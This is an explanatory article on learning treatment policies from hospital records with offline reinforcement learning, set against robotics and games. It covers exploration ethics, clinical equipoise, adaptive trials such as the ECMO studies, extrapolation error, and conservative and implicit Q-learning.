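# Learning from Records When Trial and Error Is Unethical: Medicine Compared with Robotics and Games

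## Background: learning by trial, in a simulator and from records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes an action, observes what follows and receives a number that scores the result. It then adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher total score over time. The method has produced well-known results in games, robotics and autonomous driving. Many medical problems have the same form, because a doctor also makes a series of decisions whose results may show only days later. But a program cannot practise on patients as it does on a game, so medical researchers mostly try to learn better treatment rules from records of past care.

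### A drug dose every four hours

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They must repeatedly decide how much of each to give. A dose of fluid that helps now may do harm later, because too much fluid can collect in the tissues and harm the organs.

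Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, turned this into a reinforcement learning problem. They took the records of 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III, a large database of intensive-care stays, and divided each patient's stay, which forms one *episode*, into four-hour blocks. The *state* is what the decision-maker knows about the patient in a given block, and consists of 47 measurements, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is the pair of doses for that block, one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which gives 25 possible actions. The *reward* is zero in every block except the last, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies.

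A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The doctors whose decisions are in the database also followed a policy, though nobody wrote it down. Researchers call it the *behaviour policy* because it produced the data.

Programmers use four-hour blocks for convenience. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) point out in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* that clinicians may act within minutes of a deterioration and then leave a stable patient alone for hours. They reviewed 50 medical studies of learning policies from records, and 43 used data that had been converted to regular intervals.

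The *return* is the total reward over an episode, and the agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and Σ sums the rewards over the episode. E averages over the courses patients might follow under the policy π. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Gottesman and colleagues set γ to 0.95 and gave 100 points for survival and minus 100 for death. After 13 blocks, the average length of a stay in their data, survival is worth 0.95¹³ × 100, or about 51 points. Since 21% of their patients died, the doctors' policy has a value of roughly 0.51 × (79 − 21), or 30 points.

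*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) uses a scale that is easier to read, with a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death. It also sets γ to 1, so J(π) is the probability that a patient survives under the policy. The examples below use this scale.

The usual mathematical model for such problems is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the rewards, the probabilities of the starting states, and a table that gives the probability of each possible next state s′ when a patient in state s receives dose a. Choudhary and colleagues built such a table from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients. They sorted the patients' measurements into clusters, ended with 716 states, and calculated the probabilities by counting moves between states. For example, if doctors gave a certain dose 50 times in a certain state, and the patient moved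 to state s′ 10 of those times, the table lists the probability of that move as 0.2.

The word "Markov" refers to the strong assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The description of the patient therefore has to contain everything in the history that still matters. Gottesman and colleagues ask whether, for a vasopressor, it is enough to know the last dose, or whether one needs the total dose since admission or every single dose. The answer depends on the disease and the drug, and an algorithm cannot make up for a description that leaves out too much.

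### The value of an action

Most methods in this field estimate a *value function*, Q(s, a), which is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. On the survival scale, Q(s, a) is the patient's chance of survival after this dose, given sensible treatment later. An agent that knew the true values for the best possible policy would only have to pick the dose with the highest Q in each state.

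*Q-learning* is an algorithm that estimates these values from single steps. After each step it corrects one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term "max Q(s′, a′)" is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far one observation moves the estimate.

Suppose the estimate for a moderate dose in state s is 0.70. A patient receives that dose and four hours later is in state s′, where the highest estimate for any dose is 0.85. The reward for the step is 0 because the stay has not ended. This step therefore suggests a value of 0 + 0.85 = 0.85 for the moderate dose, which is 0.15 more than the current estimate. With α at 0.1, the algorithm raises the estimate by a tenth of that difference, to 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.715.

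Now the patient receives the promising dose in s′ and dies. There is no next state, so the update moves the estimate for that dose towards 0, from 0.85 to 0.765. If another dose in s′ has an estimate of 0.80, that estimate is now the highest. When the next patient goes from s to s′ after a moderate dose, the estimate for the moderate dose will move towards 0.80, whereas it moved towards 0.85 after the first patient. Repeated updates carry the effect of a death back, one step at a time, to the estimates for decisions made many hours earlier.

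The update uses the highest estimate in s′, whether or not anyone then gives that dose. Q-learning can therefore estimate the value of one policy from decisions made under another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines off-policy learning this way and contrasts it with on-policy learning, which estimates the value of the policy the agent is currently following. This property makes it possible to learn from hospital records, where doctors made all the decisions. But basic Q-learning, which keeps a separate table entry for each state and action, is proven to reach the true values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and doctors have no reason to do that.

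### Exploration

*Exploration* means taking an action partly to learn what it does. In reinforcement learning, the agent gets feedback only on the action it took. Choudhary and colleagues observe that a patient's death does not reveal which dose would have been better. The agent can find that out only by giving other doses to similar patients.

An agent that never explores can settle permanently on a poor action. Suppose that, among patients in the same state, 70% survive with dose A and 80% with dose B. Without these figures, the agent gives each dose once, then always gives the one with the better average result so far. There is a chance of 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%, that the first patient on A lives and the first patient on B dies. Counting survival as 1 and death as 0, the average is then 1 for A and 0 for B. As more patients receive A, its average falls towards 0.7, but it can never reach 0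 because at least one patient has survived. The agent therefore never gives B again, and on average ten more patients in every hundred die than would have died with B.

A common remedy is to pick an action at random in a small share of cases, for example one in ten. With two doses, the agent then gives the apparently worse one to 5% of patients and eventually learns that B is better. After that, it still gives A to 5% of patients for as long as it keeps exploring, which causes about five additional deaths per thousand patients, whereas the same exploration in a game loses a few points.

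The number of trials needed grows quickly with the size of the problem. ICU-Sepsis has 716 states and 25 actions, which make 17,900 combinations. Estimating a survival rate near 80% with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 400 trials, so estimating each combination separately would take about seven million dosing decisions. That is a modest amount of practice for a program learning a game, but at 20 decisions per patient it would require more than 350,000 patients. This count indicates only the rough scale, since good algorithms share information between similar states.

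### Three sources of experience

An agent can get its experience by acting in the real world, by acting in a simulator, or from a fixed record of what others did. The first two allow *online* reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, updates its estimates and acts again with the improved policy. *Offline* reinforcement learning uses only the record. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning from a dataset that the behaviour policy collected once and that does not change during training. The learned policy is deployed only after training ends.

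A Q-learning program can learn from records with very little change to the algorithm. One can fill its memory with recorded steps, set the number of new steps to zero and run the same updates. Levine and colleagues warn that such a program often learns badly and can no longer explore. If a treatment that works never appears in the records, the program may be unable to discover it.

Games are the easiest case because the simulator and the real thing are the same program, so a policy that wins in training faces the same rules afterwards. Researchers also use recorded games to study offline learning. DeepMind's *RL Unplugged*, a collection of test problems for this purpose, includes datasets from Atari video games. A researcher who has trained a policy on such a record can test it by letting it play.

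Robots can learn from real trials, simulators and records. Levine and colleagues consider trial and error on a real robot arm quite feasible, although a robot meant to cook in many different homes would need a very large number of trials. Engineers therefore often train a policy in a simulator first and then transfer it to the robot, where it may perform worse because the simulator was not exact. Levine and colleagues also give the example of a robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. It could probably learn from those records to make a soup with onions and carrots.

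Hospitals have plenty of records, but good simulators exist for only a few conditions. The best known is the UVA/Padova model of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies before an insulin-dosing algorithm goes to human trials. ICU-Sepsis is also a simulator, and an agent can practise in it without limit, but Choudhary and colleagues derived it from records by counting, so it can't contain reliable information about doses that doctors hardly ever gave. They offer it as a test for algorithms and state that nobody should use it to guide treatment.

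Patients cannot serve as the training environment, because an agent that learns by trial starts out knowing nothing and would make its mistakes on them. Levine and colleagues rule out using a partly trained policy on patients, and Frost and colleagues consider the risk unjustifiable outside a formal trial. In the ICU-Sepsis model, 78% of patients survive when an agent doses at random and 88% survive under the best policy, which gives a rough idea of the harm. The model probably understates the danger of random dosing, because when the agent picks a dose that doctors rarely gave in that state, the model replaces it with a random choice among the doses they gave regularly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes exploration as dangerous because it can lead into traps from which the agent cannot recover. In medicine such a trap can be the patient's death, whereas a game can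 be restarted after a loss.

### How to judge a policy without trying it

The restriction affects judging a policy as much as learning one. Gottesman and colleagues note that the value of a treatment policy would be easy to calculate if researchers could try it on many patients and average the outcomes. Since they usually cannot, they estimate it from data that the doctors' policy produced, a task known as *off-policy evaluation*.

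When the same authors applied a standard algorithm to their sepsis records, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. In the records, nearly all very sick patients received aggressive treatment and many of them died, while almost none went without treatment. The records gave good evidence that aggressive treatment often ends in death and no evidence about minimal treatment, which the algorithm recommended. A clinician would notice this mistake at once but could easily miss a subtler one, such as a slightly wrong dose for a certain group of patients.

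When nobody may simply try a policy to see whether it is good, researchers need other evidence, and in medicine they have so far relied overwhelmingly on historical data. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 tested their policies only on historical data, two used a simulated environment, and three tested a policy prospectively, on patients treated after the study had begun.

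## Why trial and error on patients is restricted, and what experiments are allowed

Medicine restricts trial and error on patients but still allows experiments. In many trials, researchers assign drugs at random, and in some they adjust the odds as results come in, much as a learning agent does.

An agent that explores gives some patients care that it estimates to be worse. The argument against exploration is that this is wrong, because a clinician owes every patient the best available care and the harm may be irreversible.

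### Whose belief counts

An agent that picks a dose at random in one case in ten gives some patients a dose it rates as worse. Its table of values nearly always has a single highest entry, so almost every random choice goes against its estimates. But those estimates may rest on very little data. If 7 of 10 patients survived on one dose and 8 of 10 on another, the agent ranks the second dose higher, though no sensible doctor would change practice over a difference of one patient.

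*Equipoise* is the term in medical ethics for genuine uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. Under equipoise, assigning a patient's treatment at random does not deny them a treatment known to be better. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that most writers had understood the idea too strictly. They required what he called theoretical equipoise, in which all the evidence for the two treatments, including hunches, balances exactly. The slightest new evidence upsets that balance. Each pair of patients counts equally in a trial's statistics, so an investigator who has qualms about enrolling the last pair should have had them after the first. Investigators also tend to lose theoretical equipoise before the trial begins, because they propose a trial only when the new treatment seems worth the risk.

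Freedman's alternative is *clinical equipoise*, which exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about the preferred treatment, or soon will. An investigator may firmly prefer treatment B, and even want it for her own family, as long as she accepts that competent colleagues prefer treatment A. Freedman considers a trial ethical only if clinical equipoise exists at the start and the design makes it reasonable to expect that a successful trial will settle the dispute. Equipoise ends when the results are so strong that no open-minded clinician who knew them would still favour A.

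These conditions rule out trials of treatments that no expert supports. For this reason, Freedman considers it unethical to run a trial of a discredited remedy such as the cancer treatment Laetrile. By the same reasoning, researchers could not randomize the sickest sepsis patients to the minimal treatment that Gottesman and colleagues' algorithm recommended unless better evidence first persuaded some experts that it might work.

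Freedman doesn't specify how many experts must disagree for clinical equipoise to exist, so a stubborn minority could prolong a dispute after good evidence was available. Still, clinical equipoise is a much better test for a learning agent than the agent's own ranking of treatments, which changes with every patient.

### What a clinician owes the patient

Several writers tried to defend clinical trials by arguing for a weaker duty to give the best care. The statistician Paul Meier thought most people would give up a modest expected benefit so that others could learn something. Freedman doubts that enough patients would, especially among the very ill, who are the focus of many of the most important trials. Don Marquis suggested that only an ethics of conscription could justify existing practice. Freedman answers that conscription might allow trials to continue but would hardly justify them.

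He keeps the duty to give the best care but defines "best" by the profession's judgment, not the individual doctor's. Doctors earn their licences by learning what the profession has established, and courts judge them by what other doctors do. A doctor therefore has no duty to act on a private hunch, and while experts are divided, either treatment counts as good medicine. The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody later objected that a researcher is not acting as the patient's doctor, so the duty to give the best care does not govern trials. They argued that the rules should instead protect participants from exploitation and excessive risk. Even on their view, an agent could not try doses on patients freely, because it would expose them to risks that no research question justified.

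Consent alone does not solve the problem either. Freedman argues that a competent doctor should not offer a treatment she judges inferior, even to a patient who would accept it. Consent instead lets patients refuse. A doctor who prefers one treatment can tell the patient so and explain that equally competent colleagues disagree.

The current Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association revised in October 2024, requires an independent ethics committee to approve research before it begins and participants to give free and informed consent. Researchers must reconsider or stop a study when its risks outweigh its potential benefits or it has produced conclusive proof. The Declaration also puts the rights and interests of each participant above the goal of gaining knowledge.

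Most large trials have a monitoring committee that sees the results as they accumulate, while the investigators do not. Freedman objects to using such committees to keep investigators in equipoise. He argues that a doctor who agrees to remain ignorant of relevant results is like one who fails to call the laboratory for a patient's test results. His objection is much weaker under clinical equipoise, because early results that would not convince the profession do not oblige any doctor to switch treatments.

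### Irreversible harm, and the harm of not learning

The harm from exploration ranges from trivial to permanent. A badly timed phone message annoys someone for a moment, while a wrong dose of a vasopressor can kill. The Declaration of Helsinki makes a similar distinction. It normally requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one. They may give participants something less effective only if there are compelling scientific reasons and doing so adds no risk of serious or irreversible harm.

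Refusing to experiment can also do irreversible harm. *The Clinical Trial*, a history and survey of trial methods, describes Benjamin Rush, a famous eighteenth-century Philadelphia physician who treated yellow fever with purges and heavy bleeding. The book concludes that he probably killed large numbers of people, yet he believed he was helping because he had no untreated patients for comparison. Controlled comparison became routine only recently. None of the 29 treatment trials that the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported in 1953 was randomized, but 57% of those it reported in 1979 were.

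To compare the two harms, suppose that dose A, with 70% survival, is the usual treatment, and doctors do not know that dose B, with 80% survival, is better. A trial that gives each dose to 290 patients has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the A group, which receives the usual treatment, about 29 patients die who would have lived with B. If doctors never run the trial and treat the next 10,000 patients with A, about 1,000 die who would have lived with B.

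The argument against exploration therefore applies to unrestricted exploration, in which an agent may try any action on anyone for as long as it keeps learning, including actions that no expert would defend. It still allows bounded randomization, in which researchers randomly assign consenting patients to treatments that experts seriously consider. Such a study needs independent oversight, stopping rules and enough patients to answer the question.

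### Designs that learn during the trial

In an ordinary trial, a patient's chance of getting each treatment stays fixed, often at one half. William Thompson's 1933 paper in *Biometrika* proposed a method closer to reinforcement learning. Each new patient would get a treatment with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the better one.

Suppose again that the first patient on A lives and the first on B dies, which leads an agent that never explores to abandon B for good. If every survival rate was equally plausible at the start, the probability that B is better is now one in six, so Thompson's rule gives the next patient a one-in-six chance of receiving B. Later results will gradually raise that chance if B is better and lower it towards zero if B is worse, so the rule explores less as the evidence grows.

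Statisticians call this *response-adaptive randomization*. It is a type of *adaptive design*, in which researchers plan before the trial how early results may change it. The latest regulatory guidance on these designs is *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a non-binding draft that an international council of regulators and drug companies prepared and FDA published. According to the draft, stopping a trial early once there is convincing evidence that the treatment works has an ethical advantage, because fewer people then receive an inferior treatment.

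FDA is more cautious about changing the odds. The main danger is that patients or their general care may change while the trial is running. Imagine that A and B are equally good, but that 60% of patients survive in the first half of a trial and 80% in the second half, because hospitals have improved. By bad luck B looks better early on, so the odds move towards it:

| | Patients on A | Survivors on A | Patients on B | Survivors on B |
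|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First half | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Second half | 20 | 16 | 80 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 100 | 76 |

B appears to save 12 more patients per hundred than A, even though it is no more effective. Comparing A with B within each half of the trial removes this error. The FDA therefore suggests changing the odds of assignment only once or a few times and combining the evidence from each stage using weights fixed in advance. It also warns that an algorithm designed to maximize effectiveness may assign too few patients to a treatment that is slightly less effective but safer.

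The draft discourages rules that assign treatments without any randomness, such as repeating a treatment after a success and switching after a failure. Doctors could then predict the next treatment and, knowingly or not, let that influence which patient they enrol. Researchers must also justify any adaptive design against simpler alternatives. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies objected to this requirement because it seemed to demand more effort than justifying an ordinary trial.

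### Twelve newborns and one control

The best-known dispute about adaptive randomization is over extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it, giving failing lungs time to recover. In 1985 Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported a trial of ECMO in newborns with severe respiratory failure. They expected about 80% of such infants to die with conventional treatment, based on past cases.

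Their method works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. Each draw decides one infant's treatment, and the ball goes back. The researchers then add a ball for the same treatment if the infant survives, or for the other treatment if the infant dies.

The first infant received ECMO and survived, so the urn held two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second had a one-in-three chance of conventional treatment, received it and died. This raised the chance of ECMO to three in four, and each later survivor raised it further. The next ten infants all received ECMO and survived. In total, all 11 infants given ECMO survived, and the only infant given conventional treatment died.

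Supporters could say that the design had done what it was meant to do, since a trial of the same size with equal groups would have put five more infants on the treatment that appeared worse. Critics answered that one control infant proves very little. If conventional treatment saved 20% of such infants, a single death had a probability of 80%. If it saved 60%, a death still had a probability of 40%. The case for ECMO therefore depended heavily on past patients, and the trial had been meant to replace that kind of comparison. Even if ECMO made no difference and exactly one of the twelve infants was bound to die, there was a one-in-twelve chance that a randomly chosen control would be that infant. (This simple figure ignores the changing odds, and statisticians disagreed about how to allow for them.)

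Doctors in Boston then ran a second trial, which they reported in 1989. They assigned infants to the two treatments with equal odds until four had died on one of them. By then, 4 of 10 had died with conventional care and none of 9 with ECMO. The doctors gave ECMO to the next 20 infants, of whom 19 survived. Some critics thought that the earlier results had already made it wrong to withhold ECMO. Others objected that the doctors had asked for consent only from the parents of infants assigned to ECMO.

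A British trial that reported in 1996 settled the question for most doctors. It assigned 185 infants to ECMO or conventional care with equal odds. Of the 93 infants assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care. At the ECMO group's death rate, about 24 fewer infants would have died in the conventional group.

By Freedman's standard the Michigan design was weak, because nobody could reasonably expect a trial with so few controls to settle the dispute. It protected the infants in the trial, but others had to serve as controls later. The later deaths cannot be blamed entirely on the design, since a larger trial in 1985 would also have needed controls. But an adaptive rule that shifts patients too quickly to the treatment that seems better can save a few of them while leaving too little evidence to protect many more.

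### Learning online from phone messages

Online learning with patients is much easier to defend when each action carries little risk. Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that mobile health programs can permit rapid randomization that would be unethical for a high-risk treatment. Researchers do this in *micro-randomized trials*, which randomly choose actions for the same person many times, often several times a day, and measure what happens shortly after each decision.

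HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking, is the standard example. In 2019, Predrag Klasnja and colleagues reported a six-week trial of the app with 44 adults. At up to five moments a day, the app decided at random whether to send each person a suggestion to be active, for a total of up to 9,240 randomized decisions. A suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by 14% on average, about 35 steps, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The increase was 66% at the start of the study and faded over the following weeks.

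The odds in that trial did not depend on earlier results. A later version of HeartSteps used an algorithm based on Thompson's idea to learn, during the study, when a suggestion was likely to help. The Oralytics trial applied the same approach to toothbrushing. Its algorithm chose twice a day whether to send an encouraging message, and the researchers kept the probability of sending one between 20% and 80%. The limits prevent the algorithm from settling too early on one choice and leave enough randomness for researchers to measure the messages' effect afterwards.

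These are real cases of reinforcement learning by trial on people, but they provide little evidence about drugs. As Zhao points out, the reward is often a short-term behaviour, and taking more steps in the next half hour may not lead to better health years later. Repeated messages can also become a burden, and a person who stops responding may have abandoned the app.

### The cost of an error elsewhere

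An error in a game only loses points, but a robot working alone can break a part or damage its surroundings. The damage takes time and money to repair, but engineers can limit it by fencing off the robot and restricting its force. Near people, the same robot can cause injuries as irreversible as those from a medical error. Bystanders may also have no chance to consent, which is one reason companies put safety drivers in self-driving cars during road tests.

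A robot near people can often stop and wait safely, an option that medicine lacks. A patient with sepsis keeps getting worse while doctors decide, and giving no drug is itself a treatment decision that can be fatal.

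## What a fixed record can and cannot teach

Ordinary Q-learning, when applied to hospital records, tends to recommend treatments that rarely appear in them. Newer algorithms largely prevent this, but they cannot make up for patient information missing from the records, such as how ill each patient looked to the doctor.

### How the error starts and spreads

Suppose that 500 patients in the records reached state s′ and received one last dose of a drug, after which they either recovered or died. A Q-learning program estimates the chance of survival for each option:

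| Dose in s′ | Patients in the records | True survival | Estimated survival |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Low | 50 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Moderate | 300 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| High | 150 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Most modern programs store their estimates in a neural network, which fills gaps by extending patterns from similar cases. This network was trained on records of many healthier patients who did well without the drug, so it estimates survival without the drug at 0.95. The records contain no patient in s′ whose outcome could correct that estimate.

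Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, so it treats s′ as worth 0.95. Suppose that a moderate dose in an earlier state s always leads to s′. Repeated updates then raise the estimated value of that dose to 0.95, although even the best treatment in s′ saves only 80% of patients. A low dose in s leads elsewhere and has a correct value of 0.85. The program therefore chooses the moderate dose in s, even if the records contain thousands of patients on each dose. Patients then get a moderate dose in s and no treatment in s′, and 40% survive instead of 85%.

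An agent learning online would discover the mistake by withholding the drug from some patients in s′. About 60% of them would die, and the estimate would fall towards 0.40. Offline, the estimate stays wrong and may grow. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes a vicious circle in which a network that raises the values of recorded actions also raises the inflated value of a similar unrecorded action, because it treats similar inputs alike.

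Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem *extrapolation error*. They trained agents on fixed records from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two agents trained on the same data as one of them collected it, and the other did much worse in every trial. In another, an agent trained on data from an expert. It soon chose actions the expert had never taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

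This error can occur without a neural network. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even if each estimate alone is right on average. Suppose ten doses each have a true survival rate of 70%, and only three patients received each one. The chance that all three patients on a given dose survive is 0.7³, or 34%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten doses is 98%, so the program will almost certainly find a dose that appears never to fail.

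### Coverage

*Coverage* measures how well the records match what a new policy would do. Let d(s, a) be the share of the new policy's decisions in which a patient is in state s and receives dose a, and let μ(s, a) be the share of such decisions in the records. The coverage ratio is the largest value of one divided by the other:

C(π) = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

If 4% of the new policy's decisions would be low doses in s′, and they make up 0.1% of the decisions in the records, the ratio is at least 40. It is 1 if the new policy produced the records itself, and infinite if the policy would ever take an action in a state where the records never show it. States matter as well as actions because a policy that changes an early dose may put patients in conditions that were rare under the doctors' care. However, no single patient needs to have received the new policy's whole course of treatment. If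 some patients received the first half and others the second, Q-learning can combine their records.

*Full coverage* means that the ratio is limited for every possible policy. Q-learning with a table then approaches the best policy as the records grow. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that for a similar guarantee with neural networks, the network's ability to represent the true values is often not enough. A common additional condition, called Bellman completeness, is that the network can also represent the result of every update along the way.

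*Partial coverage* means that the records cover a good policy but not every policy. This is the usual situation. For example, *A Tutorial* (2025) notes that driving data from people cover only the ways in which people drive. Ordinary Q-learning can fail here, but *pessimism*, which lowers the value of poorly recorded actions, can succeed. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, proved that a pessimistic algorithm falls short of the best policy by at most about

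√(C × S × H / N)

Here C is the coverage ratio of the best policy, S is the number of states, and N is the number of recorded decisions. H is the effective length of an episode, 1/(1 − γ). The formula leaves out constants and smaller terms, and it assumes a total reward of at most 1, as on the survival scale. Doubling C doubles the number of records needed for the same guarantee. Pessimism works because it prevents a rarely recorded action from being chosen only because its value was overestimated by chance, and it hardly changes the values of the best policy's well-recorded actions.

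That proof applies when values are stored in a table. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that the same result does not hold when a program must choose from a given set of value functions, as it does with a neural network. This is true even if the set contains the true function, is Bellman complete and has only four members.

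In a medical version of the counterexample, two opening treatments are almost equally good, provided that the right care follows. The records contain the right follow-up care for the slightly better opening, but not for the other. If the program picks the wrong opening, it has to guess at the follow-up and may lose much of the benefit. It could avoid this by detecting the small difference between the openings, but that takes on the order of 10,000 cases if they differ by one percentage point. It could instead trace which opening leads to which later condition, but the intermediate states are so numerous that the same one rarely appears twice. The difficulty disappears under further conditions, for instance if the best action in each state is better than the next best by a clear margin.

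If the records contain no examples of a treatment, no method can guarantee a good recommendation about it. Imagine two hospitals with identical records, neither of which has ever used a certain dose. The dose would save every patient in one hospital and kill every patient in the other. A program given only the records must make the same recommendation in both, so it will be wrong in one of them. Giving rare cases more weight in training does not help, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out, because there are no cases to weight. Researchers can only add an assumption, such as that similar doses have similar effects.

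### Copying the doctors

The simplest way to stay within the records is *behavioural cloning*, or imitation. It trains a policy to predict what the doctor did by maximizing the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded decisions. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) recommends it as a baseline for every offline learning problem.

Cloning ignores rewards, so it copies poor decisions as well as good ones. In s′ it gives 60% of patients a moderate dose, 30% a high dose and 10% a low dose, as the doctors did. On average 77.5% survive, compared with 80% if everyone received the moderate dose. This loss is small compared with Q-learning's in the same state.

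### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep Q-learning but add a penalty to it. Their algorithm, CQL, chooses the values Q that minimize

α [E_μ Q(s, a) − E_β Q(s, a)] + ½ E [(Q(s, a) − target)²]

The last term is the ordinary Q-learning error, in which the target is the reward plus the value of the next state. The bracket contains the average value of the actions chosen by the learned policy μ, minus the average value of the actions the doctors took under their policy β. Minimizing this difference lowers values that are high only for actions the doctors avoided, and α sets how strongly it does so.

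For the last decision in s′, if a policy always gives dose a, CQL lowers the recorded survival rate by α × (1/β(a) − 1), where β(a) is the share of patients who received that dose. With α at 0.05, the moderate dose falls from 0.81 to 0.78, the high dose from 0.74 to 0.62, and the low dose from 0.68 to 0.23. When values are stored in a table, the penalty for the option that nobody received has no limit. CQL therefore chooses the moderate dose.

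With a large enough α, the predicted value of the policy is no higher than its true value. The proof covers tables and some simpler kinds of function, but not deep networks in general. On three Hopper datasets, CQL's predictions were between 7 and 43 points too low. An older safeguard, which trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate, was at least 2,000 points too high on all three, and 26 trillion too high in the worst case. Liu and colleagues have since given the first analysis, under additional conditions, of how many records CQL needs when it does not use a table.

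Pessimism can lead to a worse recommendation when the usual treatment is not the best one. Suppose that 45 of the 50 patients on the low dose had survived, which is fairly good evidence for a survival rate near 0.90. With the same α, CQL would still value the low dose at 0.45 and recommend the moderate one. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, encountered this problem with diabetes and sepsis records, in which a few treatments dominate. They addressed it by sampling the rarer treatments more often during training. If each of the three recorded doses made up a third of the sample, the penalty on the low dose would fall from 0.45 to 0.10, and CQL would choose it. But sampling the same 50 patients more often adds no evidence about the dose, so the method also gives more influence to rare doses that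 did well by luck.

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce excessive pessimism in another way. Their updates use several consecutive recorded steps, whereas ordinary Q-learning relies on an estimate after a single step. This draws the values closer to those of the behaviour policy, so the algorithm needs a smaller penalty. They report a guarantee that the learned policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

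### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the problem by never asking for the value of an unrecorded action. Their method, IQL, learns a separate value V(s) for each state from the doses that patients there actually received. It chooses V(s) to minimize a lopsided squared error:

E [w × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²], where w = τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s), and 1 − τ if it is below

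At τ = 0.5 the weights are equal, and V(s) is the average over the recorded doses. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best recorded dose. In s′, the value is 0.776 at τ = 0.5, 0.791 at τ = 0.7 and 0.804 at τ = 0.9, and none of these calculations uses the false estimate of 0.95. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ = 0.7 as a balance between using the best recorded actions and avoiding noise.

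IQL then updates Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error, which averages over luck in how patients respond. If the algorithm applied the lopsided error directly to outcomes, it would give patients who survived a poor treatment by luck more weight than those who died. Because the two steps are separate, the estimates are optimistic only about the choice of dose.

To obtain a policy, IQL copies the recorded decisions but gives more weight to those whose Q(s, a) is high relative to V(s). When the setting that controls this weighting is at its lowest, IQL is plain imitation, and as the setting rises, IQL increasingly favours the best recorded dose. IQL does not penalise doses with few records, so a dose given to only two patients, both of whom survived, can still look too good.

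### Planning in a learned model

Another approach is to build a model of the patient from the records, as Choudhary and colleagues did for sepsis, and to plan treatment in the model. The danger is that the planner finds treatments that work only because the model is wrong. The algorithm that Kumar, Hong and colleagues analysed therefore subtracts a penalty b from the reward wherever the model rests on little data:

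Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

P is the estimated probability of each next state. The penalty b shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients who received dose a in state s. A simple version is b = 0.5/√n, which gives a penalty of 0.03 for the moderate dose, with 300 patients, and 0.07 for the low dose, with 50. If 45 of those 50 patients had survived, the low dose would be worth 0.83 after the penalty, more than the moderate dose's 0.78.

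This planner found the better dose that CQL missed because the planner's penalty depends on the number of patients who received a dose, while CQL's depends on the share who did. With a smaller α, CQL would also have found it. But researchers must choose α or the size of b without trying the policies on patients, so they have to estimate each policy's value from the same records.

### When offline learning should beat imitation

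If the records come from an expert who always makes the best choice, offline learning has nothing to improve. Kumar, Hong and colleagues proved that no algorithm can then do much better than cloning in the worst case. But if the expert makes mistakes, the guarantee for cloning includes an error term, (C − 1) × H/2, that more records do not reduce. Pessimistic learning's error does shrink with more records, if they cover the best policy.

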